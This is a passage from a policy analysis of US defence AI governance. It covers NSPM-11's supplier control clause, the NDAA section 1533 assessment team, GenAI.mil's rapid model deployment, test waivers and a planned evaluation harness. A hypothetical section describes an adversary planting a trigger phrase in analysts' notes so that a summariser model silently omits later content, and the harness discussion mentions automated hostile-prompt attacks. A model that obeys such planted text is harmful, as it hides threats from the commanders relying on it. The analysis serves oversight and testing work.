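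The memorandum does not define "pattern". A single unauthorised patch would hardly count as one, but three might. The policies are also so broad that a company could struggle to tell what would breach them. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become contract requirements, which would at least give suppliers definite terms to comply with.

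Ending a contract can deprive a unit of a working model, so agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as urgent operations or testing. They must report each exception in writing to two of the President's senior advisers within 30 days, and they may not delegate the report. The memorandum assigns few other decisions to a particular person.

The control clause names no such person and is addressed to "the national security enterprise" as a whole. The memorandum's sentence on the accountability of commanders and agency heads does not fill the gap, because it covers only civil liberties, privacy, censorship and bias. If a supplier turns out to have had an off switch, NSPM-11 does not determine whether the programme manager, the CIO or the Secretary should have known. Even on civil liberties, the privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential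 Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service".

### The documents due in September and October

NSPM-11 sets deadlines of 90 and 120 days, which fell on 3 September and 3 October 2026. Three of its tasks directly concern security and testing.

| Due | Document | Who must produce it | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements | The White House budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems | They issue it themselves |
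| 3 October | Joint strategy and guidance that set baseline AI security practices | The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of the National Security Agency | Four senior officials close to the President review it first |
| 3 October | Standard methods for test and evaluation | The Secretary of Defense, through the Director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence | Two of those officials review it first; publication only "where appropriate" |

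Other tasks include a classified annex and the revised directive on autonomous weapons, both due in September. By October the agencies had to form partnerships with willing companies to protect frontier models. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises and help with vetting staff.

It is unclear which of the three documents the government has published. If the two October documents have not been published, that is only weak evidence of a missed deadline, because the officials could submit a draft on time and leave it under review for months. The test methods may also be partly classified.

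DoD's own AI security policy under section 1512 was due on 16 June, eleven days after the President signed the memorandum and more than three months before the deadline for the baseline practices. If DoD met its deadline, it may have to revise the policy to match the practices. The standard test methods could be more useful to DoD because its operational test manual leaves out generative AI, but the memorandum does not require the methods to cover it.

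### A patch that cannot wait

The control clause is easy to defend against a supplier with bad intentions. A harder case is a supplier that wants to help.

Suppose the company that supplies the Army's summariser learns from a civilian customer that a certain phrase makes the model leave out everything after it. An enemy who knew this could plant the phrase in a document that analysts copy into their notes, and the commander's summary would omit any launchers mentioned after it. Within three hours, the company could write a filter that removes the phrase, but retraining the model would take two weeks.

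If the summariser runs on DoD's servers and the supplier has no access to them, the supplier has to give DoD the filter and wait for DoD to install it. Claude Gov works similarly. Its deployed models do not change, and DoD tests each new version before it replaces the old one. If the summariser runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier could install the filter without telling anyone, which the clause is supposed to prevent.

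There are good reasons to rule it out. A filter written in three hours may be crude and also delete some harmless notes. The summariser might then mention only 70% of the sorter's finds, down from 90%. The commander would learn of 63 launchers in 100 instead of 81, and nobody in the unit would know why the number fell. An attacker who broke into the supplier could use the same channel to send a patch that hides every launcher.

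However, if the cybersecurity team and the testers take three days to approve the patch, the summariser will have a known flaw until Thursday. The supplier might also hesitate to act if it feared that unauthorised fixes would count towards a "pattern of conduct". The clause does not require the supplier to report the flaw. The proposed S. 5601 would, but its seven-day limit is too long for this case.

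DoD can still act at once, because the clause restricts companies and adversaries but lets the government switch off its own system. The unit could turn off the summariser at 09:30 and have analysts read the notes themselves, as they did before the Army bought it. That would be the right response here, but a bad one for a model that warns an air defence battery of incoming missiles, where an hour without the model could be worse than an hour with the flaw. In that case, the unit might go back to an earlier version, if that version lacks the flaw and somebody has kept it ready.

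The choice also depends on facts that different people hold. The supplier knows how the flaw works and how many outsiders have heard of it, while the commander knows what the unit needs from the model that day. The crude filter does more harm than the flaw if no enemy knows the phrase, but if an enemy is already using it, 63 launchers are far better than none. Someone has to combine these facts quickly, and NSPM-11 does not specify who, how fast they must answer, or whether they can approve some changes in advance.

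The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, as with the library that shrank drone pictures slightly differently. If a "material" change were defined by size, the supplier could try to avoid the question by arguing that a filter for one phrase does not qualify. It would be safer to define a material change by its effect on test scores, though somebody would have to run the tests first.

A contract can settle most of this in advance. It can require the supplier to report a dangerous flaw within hours, and it can name an official, with a deputy for nights and weekends, who may approve an emergency fix. It can also set a short test that every emergency fix must pass before the full test is run later. For the summariser, an hour's test on old notes with known launchers would have revealed the drop from 90% to 70%. Authorizing officials are not responsible for performance, so the named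 official needs authority over both security and performance. Otherwise, the unit will have to wait for two approvals.

### Who should set the limits

The best argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know how their models fail. Amodei told DoD in January that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant to second-guess operations. If a supplier warns that its model cannot yet be trusted to choose human targets, DoD should want to know, and a contract term makes the warning hard to ignore. The law may also lag behind the technology, in which case a promise to obey it gives little protection. For instance, officials might lawfully collect millions of scattered records and then have a model combine them into profiles of everyone in a town.

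Harsh treatment of suppliers also harms DoD, which depends on them for bad news about their own models. A supplier that has watched a competitor lose its contracts has less reason to volunteer such news. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's measures could "chill" professional debate about the technology's risks.

The main argument on the government's side is about legitimacy, since voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that DoD would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Still, somebody has to grant exceptions to any limit that allows them, and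 a commander under fire cannot wait for a company to respond. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". Even an early legal critique of the designation in Lawfare granted that Claude raised "concerning vendor reliability issues".

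This problem gets worse as the number of suppliers grows. If eight suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, a system that passed work between their models would have to comply with all eight lists, and a soldier could hardly be expected to know them.

These arguments are strongest against a supplier that can interfere with a model in service, and the control clause prevents that for every supplier. They are weaker against a term that DoD can read before it signs, because DoD can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that DoD had many other vendors. The government can reply that models often arrive inside another contractor's product, under terms that DoD did not negotiate. DoD could address that problem by making its main contractors disclose such terms.

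Supplier limits also protect the public less than either side implied. Anthropic could not see how DoD used Claude, so it might have learned of a forbidden use only from the press. When Anthropic refused to give way, DoD could turn to other companies. If mass surveillance with AI needs a limit beyond existing law, Congress would have to write one that applies to any model DoD buys.

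## The Pentagon team that sets standards for assessing AI models

DoD organisations largely decide for themselves how to measure whether an AI model does its job well. Section 1533 of the FY2026 NDAA orders the Secretary of Defense to set up a cross-functional team, with members from many offices, to write one framework for assessing AI models across the department. The team is also meant to enable DoD to develop or buy models rapidly, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025).

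| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The Secretary establishes the team |
| 1 January 2027 | The Secretary designates functional leads, organisations that set assessment standards in their own area of work |
| 1 June 2027 | The team completes the framework and a governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | The Secretary finishes assessing all "major" AI systems |
| 30 June 2030 | The Secretary chooses a successor organisation and plans the handover |
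| 31 December 2030 | The team ends |

It is unclear whether DoD formed the team. As of early December 2026, six months after the deadline, there seems to be no public announcement, charter or list of members. This is only weak evidence that the team does not exist, because section 1533 does not require DoD to publish anything about it. The Secretary must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps in the table. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, presents these briefings as a natural opening for Congress to ask questions. However, the 30 days start only when a step is complete, so if the Secretary never forms the team, no briefing on its formation falls due.

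In May 2026 the CDAO's office announced a task force that places technical experts in operational units, ExecutiveGov reported. Its job is to spread the use of GenAI.mil, DoD's generative AI platform, and it is separate from the team that sets standards for assessing AI models.

### Who sits on the team

The CDAO heads the team. Section 1533 lists the other offices that must send representatives. Many of the seats go to combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or in a field such as cyber. The count below includes 11 commands, the number when the Act became law.

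| Who must be represented | Seats |
|---|---|
| The CDAO, as head | 1 |
| The office of DoD's CIO | 1 |
| The under secretary for research and engineering | 1 |
| The chief AI officers of the Army, Navy and Air Force departments | 3 |
| The CIOs of those departments | 3 |
| The acquisition executives of those departments | 3 |
| The heads of AI and of information technology on the Joint Staff | 2 |
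| The heads of AI and of information technology in each combatant command | 22 |
| Total | 36 |

The number of people could be smaller, since one officer may hold both jobs in a command. If DoD merged two commands, the total would fall by two.

Two-thirds of the seats belong to the commands and the Joint Staff, so the organisations that will use the models and suffer when they fail have a strong say. But a command's chief AI officer usually knows more about what the command wants from a model than about how to test one.

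The list leaves out the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, although the framework must contain testing procedures. It also leaves out DoD's lawyers and the under secretary for policy. Their absence matters because the team has to design a process for approving uses of AI, and whether a use is acceptable often depends on law and policy. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, the under secretary is normally one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment.

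The Secretary may add any other part of DoD to the team, so all three omissions are easy to correct. The team already has 36 seats, so three more would hardly slow it down.

### Six duties and a framework

The team has six duties:

- develop a standard framework for assessing the models DoD already uses;
- write guidelines for evaluating models that DoD is considering;
- design governance structures for developing, assessing, testing and deploying models;
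- decide what level of assessment each model needs, given the risk of its final use;
- create ways for DoD's offices to work together on all this;
- develop processes for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI.

The framework must include performance standards, documentation requirements, testing procedures, compliance with ethical principles, methods of assessment and time periods for validating models. It must also include security requirements, among them those of FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, and procedures for using assessments by other agencies.

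Performance standards could fill the largest gap in the tailoring guide. For the image sorter, the framework might require a recall figure for each climate where the Army flies drones, measured on pictures the supplier has never seen. It might also make the result expire after six months, so that somebody has to retest the sorter before winter.

Section 1533 sets no minimum scores, so none of this is certain. Basumallik and colleagues find that understandable but object that Congress left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. In *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025), the law firm WilmerHale adds that Congress did not require a list of prohibited or high-risk uses, although a Biden administration framework had one.

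The duty to match each assessment to how risky the model's use is may prove the most valuable of the six, because it would let the team require stricter tests for a sorter that replaces analysts than for one that assists them.

The timetable is slow, given that companies release new frontier models many times a year. The President's memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered a review, due by 3 October 2026, of how DoD and the intelligence agencies buy AI. The team's framework is due eight months later. DoD may therefore rewrite its purchasing rules before it has a standard way to evaluate what it buys, and Basumallik and colleagues note that nobody has explained how the two efforts will fit together.

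### Functional leads

Section 1533 has the Secretary designate functional leads because a single team could hardly write good standards for medical scans, payroll and missile warning. The Act itself names only one of these leads, the CDAO, for business systems. It also has the CDAO give the whole department guidance on commercial models.

For every other area, the Secretary must consider an organisation's expertise, its ability to set assessment standards and its "equities", the Pentagon's term for its stake in the matter. An intelligence agency that depends on finding launchers, for example, has such a stake. It knows which mistakes matter most, but it may also own the model it would be judging.

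Leads will disagree about systems that fall under more than one area. The Army's sorter produces intelligence, but a commander may also use its output to choose targets. An intelligence lead might tolerate many false alarms because an analyst checks each one, while a targeting lead might insist on high precision. Section 1533 does not establish which standard would apply to the sorter, or whether the team could overrule either lead. The leads don't automatically get seats on the team, so the Secretary would be wise to give them seats before June 2027, while the framework is still a draft.

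### Which systems DoD must assess

The framework is for AI models in general, but the Secretary has to complete assessments only of "major artificial intelligence systems". A system is major if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that DoD rates as high-impact, or one whose compromise would have "a serious adverse effect" on operations, assets or people.
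2. At least 500 DoD users use it each year.
3. It supports military operations, training or planning, or other DoD functions such as human resources.

Systems that DoD uses only for research, development or testing, and has not deployed, do not count.

The third condition excludes almost nothing. The first is also less strict than it looks, because the federal standard for security ratings uses "serious" to describe moderate harm and reserves "severe or catastrophic" for high-impact systems. In practice, the number of users will often determine whether the conditions are met.

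A hypothetical chatbot that 300,000 people in DoD use to draft emails and summarise documents would easily pass the test on users, and it would support ordinary administration. If it ran on a network with sensitive documents, it would also meet the first condition, because an intruder who took it over could do serious harm. DoD would then have to assess it by 1 January 2028. The real GenAI.mil is larger, with 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). A chatbot cut off from every important system might not have to be assessed, however many people used it.

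A model that recommends targets to 40 officers in one headquarters supports military operations, and people could die if an enemy corrupted it. But a system must meet every condition to count as major, and 40 users is below the threshold of 500. The Secretary therefore has no duty under section 1533 to assess the model, however dangerous it is.

Whether a tool qualifies for assessment may also depend on whether DoD counts each installation as a separate system. Suppose 13 headquarters each have 40 people using the same targeting aid. Counted as one system, it has 520 users, which is enough to qualify, but none of the 13 installations would qualify separately. An office that wanted to avoid an assessment would therefore have a reason to prefer separate counts.

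Congress had a practical reason for some kind of threshold. DoD reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The law allows only seven months between the framework and the last assessment. If 70 of those uses involved major systems, DoD would have to finish ten assessments a month.

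The number of users gives a reasonable idea of how many people a leak or a bad answer might reach, but it is a poor measure of how much harm one mistake can do. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of DoD's most powerful systems may be available to only a few people. Congress could have covered the targeting aid and still kept the number of assessments manageable by requiring them for systems with 500 users *or* a role in the use of force.

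The targeting aid would still face some checks. It needs an approved host, and the rules on operational testing or autonomous weapons may apply to it. The team could also assign it the highest level of assessment because of its use, but no law sets a deadline for carrying out that assessment.

Even when a system qualifies, the Secretary must assess the *system* with a framework for AI *models*. The sorter and the summariser could each pass, yet the two combined could miss too many launchers. The framework will reveal this only if the team chooses to include tests of models working together.

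### Who can stop a deployment

Suppose the framework is complete, the sorter has enough users to count as a major system, and the relevant lead requires it to find 95% of launchers. If the assessment shows that it finds 90%, Section 1533 does not determine what happens next.

The Secretary must assess the system, but the law does not require anyone to act on the result. The team must develop a process for approving uses of AI, but the law names no final approver and gives the team no express power to stop a deployment. The authorizing official is not accountable for performance. The programme manager may want to keep the sorter because the contract for a replacement would take a year, and the commander may never see the assessment. The sorter could therefore stay in service even if everyone did their duty under section 1533.

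The Secretary could fix this without new legislation. Section 1533 establishes the team under section 911 of the FY2017 NDAA, the general law on DoD's cross-functional teams. Section 911 lets the Secretary delegate to such a team whatever decision-making authority it needs, according to GAO's *More Progress Needed for DOD to Meet Outstanding Statutory Requirements* (2020). The Secretary could therefore use a short memorandum to give the team the power to suspend a system that fails.

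It would probably be better to give the power to suspend systems to one named official, who could decide using evidence from the team. A committee of 36 would be slow in a crisis, and if it suspended the wrong system or failed to suspend the right one, each member could blame the others.

Another group currently has clearer power to remove requirements than the team has to enforce them. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a "barrier removal SWAT team" in the research and engineering office. According to the War Department, it can waive requirements that do not come from statute, and Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the barriers. A statute requires major systems to be assessed, so the group cannot waive that duty. But the 95% pass mark would come from DoD, so the group could argue that it may waive the mark, even though the Army would still have to assess the sorter.

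Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, similarly thinks DoD may carry out the framework with less concern for safety than the law's wording suggests. He bases this on Hegseth's AI strategy, which accepts "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

### A leader who promotes AI and assesses it

The CDAO has had mixed duties from the start. When it reached full operation in June 2022, Defense News (2022) described it as an overseer, an expeditor and an enabler of AI. The pressure to expedite has since grown. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy put the CDAO in charge of seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He also told the CDAO to create measures of how fast DoD deploys these projects and to report on them at least monthly.

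A monthly report on speed can easily take priority over a framework due in 2027. If the CDAO delays a model for three weeks to repeat a test, the next report will show the delay, but no report will show a failure that the test may have prevented.

The conflict of interest is greatest for GenAI.mil. The CDAO's office runs the platform, gives guidance on its commercial models, and is the functional lead for business systems. An unfavourable assessment of the chatbot would reflect badly on the CDAO's own project, so another office should assess it, even if every official involved is honest.

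DoD also moved the CDAO down a level. According to GAO, the CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025. It is now under the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, whose office also houses the team for removing barriers. Andrew Mapes, an official in the CDAO's office, told Federal News Network that the move sends "strong signals" that applied AI is a priority. The move may well help adoption, but it complicates assessment because the head of the team that sets the tests now works for an official with a strong interest in rapid deployment.

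Section 911 offers a partial remedy by requiring the leader of a cross-functional team to report directly to the Secretary on the team's activities. The CDAO can therefore report an unwelcome result without going through the under secretary. But the CDAO still answers to the under secretary for everything else, which makes it uncomfortable to bypass that official often.

There is a serious argument for keeping the two roles together. Soldiers will avoid a tool they distrust, so careful testing can speed adoption. GAO reports that DoD's approach to "Responsible AI", its programme for safe and ethical use, rests on this idea. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". People who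 build and deploy models also learn how they fail, and an assessor with no stake in adoption might find it safest to reject everything.

This argument is weaker when a commander in the field, rather than the office, faces the consequences of failure, and the office has to show progress every month, which leaves it little time to wait for the benefits of trust.

### What happened to earlier teams

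DoD has tried cross-functional teams before. Section 911 requires the Secretary to give each team's leader a choice of members from those whom their organisations recommend, the full-time support the team needs and the means to put members in one place. In 2018 GAO drew up eight leading practices for such teams from published research, five case studies and interviews with six experts. GAO's *DOD Needs to Take Additional Actions to Promote Department-Wide Collaboration* (2018) lists them as:

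- open and regular communication;
- well-defined goals;
- an inclusive team environment;
- support from senior management;
- a well-defined structure;
- autonomy;
- committed members;
- a leader with the power to make decisions.

DoD's best-documented team under section 911, formed in February 2019, worked on electromagnetic spectrum operations, such as jamming an enemy's radio signals and protecting American ones. GAO surveyed the team's 13 members, and 12 replied. Most thought the team communicated well, had clear goals and had an empowered leader. But fewer than half agreed that DoD's senior leaders gave the team enough resources or treated it as a priority.

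Twelve answers are a small sample, but other evidence supports them. GAO's *DOD Should Set Deadlines on Stalled Collaboration Efforts* (2019) found that officials had disagreed over who should pay for the team, which delayed its funding. The team's office was not secure enough for a third of its projects. DoD later withdrew the team's 2021 budget request because the amount was too small for the budget review process, and the team received money one quarter at a time. Despite these problems, it produced a report on Russian and Chinese electronic warfare that Congress had required.

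Section 1533 already provides some of what GAO recommends. It gives the AI team definite products and dates, and section 911 gives the team's leader access to the Secretary. But section 1533 provides no money for the team, and no law can make a Secretary take an interest in its work. A DoD study of four earlier teams found that they needed a lot of attention from senior leaders. The Secretary had supported those teams publicly, met them regularly and approved unusual ways of funding them. These cases suggest that a team whose work conflicts with the Secretary's strategy will struggle, although four cases cannot prove that the attention caused the teams' success.

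The AI team's size may also be a difficulty. It would be almost three times as large as the spectrum team, and its members would include representatives of people who already run large offices. Busy members may end up sending deputies to its meetings. To avoid this, a core of perhaps ten full-time specialists could write the framework, and the other representatives could review drafts.

DoD might also deliver the AI framework late. Section 911 required a strategy for using cross-functional teams by September 2017, but the Secretary didn't approve it until 29 October 2019, almost 26 months after the deadline. A similar delay would push the AI framework to the summer of 2029, less than a year and a half before the team is due to end. DoD had also trained none of the 23 senior appointees who should already have taken a course on leading and working with cross-functional teams.

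A department under pressure can also comply by renaming an existing group. In 2019 DoD designated two existing task forces as cross-functional teams, and GAO found that their founding documents met only some of the requirements. DoD could do the same for section 1533 with the CDAO's Responsible AI Working Council, which already brings several offices together, but the council would be a poor choice unless DoD strengthened it first. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials had other priorities, and according to Military Times it still had no charter defining its responsibilities or how often it should meet.

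A team can end without having failed. DoD dissolved its first section 911 team, which worked on background investigations for security clearances, after about 17 months because a new permanent office took over its work. Under section 1533, a successor will similarly inherit the AI team's duties, and the Secretary must report on its activities every year for three years.

### Four ways to organise evaluators

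The team writes the framework, but section 1533 does not specify who will run the tests. DoD could organise its evaluators in four ways.

A *central* group would test models for the whole department. In a *federated* arrangement, a central office sets common rules and each service or agency does its own testing. *Embedded* evaluators work inside the programme or unit that builds or uses the model. *Independent* evaluators report to someone with no responsibility for delivering the model, as DoD's operational test office does.

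The table shows how each arrangement would apply to the sorter. The last column covers a hypothetical case in which the sorter missed a launcher in snow because nobody had tested it on winter pictures.

| Arrangement | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Who answers for the missing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Strong on AI, weaker on launchers | Slows down when many programmes need tests | Good, unless the same office promotes the model | The central office |
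| Federated | Strong on launchers, uneven on AI | Many tests can run at once | Varies between services | Unclear: the Army can blame the common rules, and their authors can blame the Army |
| Embedded | Best knowledge of this sorter and its users | Fastest | Weakest | The programme manager |
| Independent | Strong on testing, but must learn the system | Often slowest | Strongest | The test office for the test, the programme manager for relying on it |

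The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the CDAO coordinate tests led by DoD rather than by suppliers, and keep a shared collection of benchmarks so that each service doesn't have to build its own. This central role would require staff, and the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026.

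Section 1533 points towards a federated arrangement, with a common framework and separate leads for each area. DoD already runs Responsible AI this way, and the results have been mixed. The CDAO gives guidance and DoD's components carry it out. Officials from four components told GAO that, while the working council was not meeting, they ran into problems that closer collaboration could have eased. GAO also warned of inconsistent interpretations of the guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. An older recommendation that DoD define each organisation's responsibilities for collaborating on AI is still open. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, made the same complaint at a hearing in May 2025, saying that DoD often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

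Evaluators embedded in the programme are the obvious choice for testing frequent, small changes. If the supplier sends a new version of the sorter every week, they can test it by the afternoon. But they are poorly suited to evaluating the sorter for the first decision to field it, because their colleagues' work, and perhaps their own promotion, depends on a good result.

An independent office can correct for this without repeating all the work. It could keep a secret set of pictures, including some of snow, forests and decoys, and run the sorter on them before its first use and after any major retraining. The Army would still do the weekly tests. If the two sets of results began to diverge, the office would have reason to investigate.

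DoD could use different arrangements for different models. The team must already set levels of assessment according to risk, and each level could determine who tests a model as well as how thoroughly. Embedded staff could assess a tool that drafts emails. The targeting aid with 40 users would need independent testers, and the team could require them even though the Act does not count the aid as a major system.

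## Testing new commercial models as fast as they are released

Independent testing takes time, but DoD's leaders want new models quickly. Under the AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), the CDAO must arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. The deadline matters most for GenAI.mil, DoD's general-purpose AI service, because a bad model there could mislead very many people in its first week.

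### How a model gets onto GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 to about 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. At first it offered only a version of Google's Gemini. Half a million people used it within a week and a million within a month, according to a Google executive in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). By late September, more than 2 million people had used the service in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

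On 31 August DoD added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, a version of xAI's model. It had also planned to offer Claude, but its dispute with Anthropic prevented this (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Users can now get "a first, second and third opinion", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. That is useful, but agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake.

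Users can also build agents by describing a task in plain language. They had built more than 100,000 by April, and the Department of Defense counted hundreds of thousands by June. Every agent combines an approved model with instructions and data that the people who approved the model may never have seen.

All three products are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers DoD's most sensitive unclassified data. The rating concerns how well the hosting environment protects that data, not whether the products' output is accurate, so a false report of a fuel delivery in a summary would not affect it.

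Most public information about the approval process also concerns security. A former defence official who took part in such tests told Nextgov (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026) that the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs DoD's networks, builds the environment for a model. This involves finding computing power, keeping track of users and their security conditions, compiling data and anticipating what people will ask for. The National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. ChatGPT Mil keeps its data inside this environment, and OpenAI does not train models on it, according to Fortune (2026).

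Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February. In June, an OpenAI official expected to deploy it in early July, but it arrived eight weeks late. It is unclear what caused the delay, what error rates DoD accepted for any of the three products, or who accepted them.

DoD's main answer to worries about errors is that people use GenAI.mil for office work. Officials from DoD and OpenAI told Nextgov that they do not want the company's models used in combat. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in June that the platform had guardrails and that its typical user was "the average employee". He added that 50,000 people had signed up for training and there was a waiting list, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Those 50,000 were about 3% of the people who had used the platform by then.

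Office work and operations are hard to separate, however. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise. Nine writers finished in six weeks what normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months, according to DoD testimony in Military Times (2026). Those figures measure the time saved but don't show whether the order was as good as one written the usual way. An error such as a missing supply route does little harm in an exercise, but a staff that likes the method will be tempted to use it for real orders.

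### The deadline and the power to waive tests

The strategy makes delivery within 30 days a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. Google missed that target with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached GenAI.mil eight weeks after commercial customers got it. A later model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, arrived on the day of its public release, according to AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, an article Google sponsored.

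Google credits the design of its cloud for letting it add new models for government users quickly. The cloud separates government work from commercial work through software, while other suppliers may use separate data centres. Once DoD has approved such an environment, the supplier can add a new model without building another environment, and usually without a new authorization to operate (ATO).

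With the same-day release of Gemini 3.5 Flash, either DoD's testers received the model before the public did, or 3 million people could use it before the testers had finished. It is unclear which happened. Early access would be much better. The deadline runs from public release, so a supplier that handed over its model 30 days early would give the testers 60 days to meet the deadline.

The Department of War strategy also lists ATOs and "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. It gives them several means:

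- The CDAO and the CIO must make full use of their legal powers to speed up delivery, including quick acceptance of other offices' ATOs.
- An office that refuses the CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering within seven days.
- The under secretary must set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement that does not come from statute.

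Like Hegseth's "barrier removal SWAT team", the board cannot waive the assessments that section 1533 requires, but it could waive a procedure in DoD's manual on operational testing. A DoD instruction requires every system to have an ATO, so the board could claim the power to waive that rule too, although federal law would still require DoD to protect its information. It is unclear whether the board has waived any test for GenAI.mil. The strategy does not require the board to consult the testers before it issues a waiver or to publish its waivers.

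There are good reasons to hurry. A new model may resist attacks that work on the old one. Employees who find the official tool out of date may paste sensitive documents into a public chatbot instead. Some rules should also be waived, such as one that required months of identical paperwork for each small update. Edwards reports that DoD is already trying out AI agents that do parts of the ATO paperwork, which could leave people more time for testing.

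The strategy's incentives are less balanced. Besides the monthly reports on speed, it bases decisions about future funding mainly on measures of use and "mission impact". The CDAO could define mission impact to include harmful errors. If it does not, a popular model that is often wrong will look like a success.

### A bill that would make the deadline law

The House has considered putting the 30-day target into statute. Section 1512 of its FY2027 defence bill, in the House Armed Services Committee's text, would have the CDAO set up an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework". The FY2026 law on AI security policy is also numbered section 1512.

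The framework would cover platforms that serve many parts of DoD, such as GenAI.mil, but not a system built for a single mission, such as the Army's image sorter. It would include:

- standard steps for bringing a new supplier or model onto a platform;
- security testing, with simulated attacks and checks on the supply chain;
- the means to run models at several levels of classification;
- faster authorization, partly by reusing evidence and inheriting the platform's protections;
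- a registry of each model's versions, performance, security status and compliance.

The registry might help users most. If a unit's summaries got worse on Tuesday, the registry could show that a new version had arrived on Monday.

Unlike the Pentagon's strategy, the bill treats testing as part of the process. The framework would have to comply with all of DoD's existing requirements for test and evaluation, and its 30-day objective applies "as appropriate". But the CDAO's annual reports to Congress would cover progress towards that objective, and the bill requires only measures of time, not a count of the faults users found after a release. The bill also names several laws that the framework must fit, including the FY2026 provisions on security policy and suppliers, but leaves out section 1533 on assessing models.

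The House committee approved the bill, including the framework, by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reports. The full House passed its version by 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. It is unclear whether that version still included the framework. A week earlier, the Senate had failed to begin debating its own bill. That bill takes a different approach, with a department-wide "ecosystem" for AI agents and a single modernised cybersecurity approval process across the services, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

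In mid-November the two chambers had still not agreed on a text. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill to "get resolved at the same time" as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Legal 500 notes that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. If this Congress ends without passing a bill, the next one will have to start again, and the framework's supporters may no longer be in charge.

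### One set of tests for every model

Thirty days is too short to design new tests for each model, but it may be long enough to run existing ones. In early 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into DoD, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose an evaluation harness for a project called Mystic Depot. An evaluation harness is software that runs the same tests on any model and reports the results. Companies had until 24 March to respond.

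The harness would have a "pluggable" design, according to Peck, a correspondent for Defense News. Suppliers' models accept requests in different formats, so such a harness normally uses a small adapter for each one, which translates the test questions into the model's format and passes the answers back. Testers could then give Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok the same 500 supply reports and score them by the same rules. The Defense Innovation Unit wants no supplier to have a built-in advantage, but if the testers refined their questions while working with Gemini, the questions may suit Gemini best.

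The questions would come from benchmarks, sets of tasks with scoring rules. ExecutiveGov reports that companies must offer a method for identifying the abilities a mission needs, breaking them into measurable tasks and building realistic scenarios, at every classification level from unclassified to top secret. For the Army's summariser, the tasks might be to mention every launcher in the analysts' notes, copy its coordinates correctly and keep reports about different launchers separate.

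The benchmarks must also set a baseline using open models, which anyone can download. If a free model mentions 88% of the launchers, a supplier's model that mentions 90% hardly justifies a large contract. The benchmarks must also be hard to game, which again requires secret questions and a steady supply of new ones.

The harness would automatically attack each model with hostile prompts and known attack patterns, so testers could repeat thousands of attacks on every new version with little effort. But stored attacks are old and usually much weaker than attacks designed for a particular defence, so DoD would still need skilled people to try to break important systems.

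It would also simulate stress and failing networks under controlled conditions. For example, if the connection drops after an agent orders spare parts but before the confirmation arrives, a badly designed agent might order them again every time the connection returns. Testers would miss this fault if they only used a good connection.

Finally, the harness should compare people working alone, the AI working alone and the two together. The invented results below show why this comparison is worth the effort.

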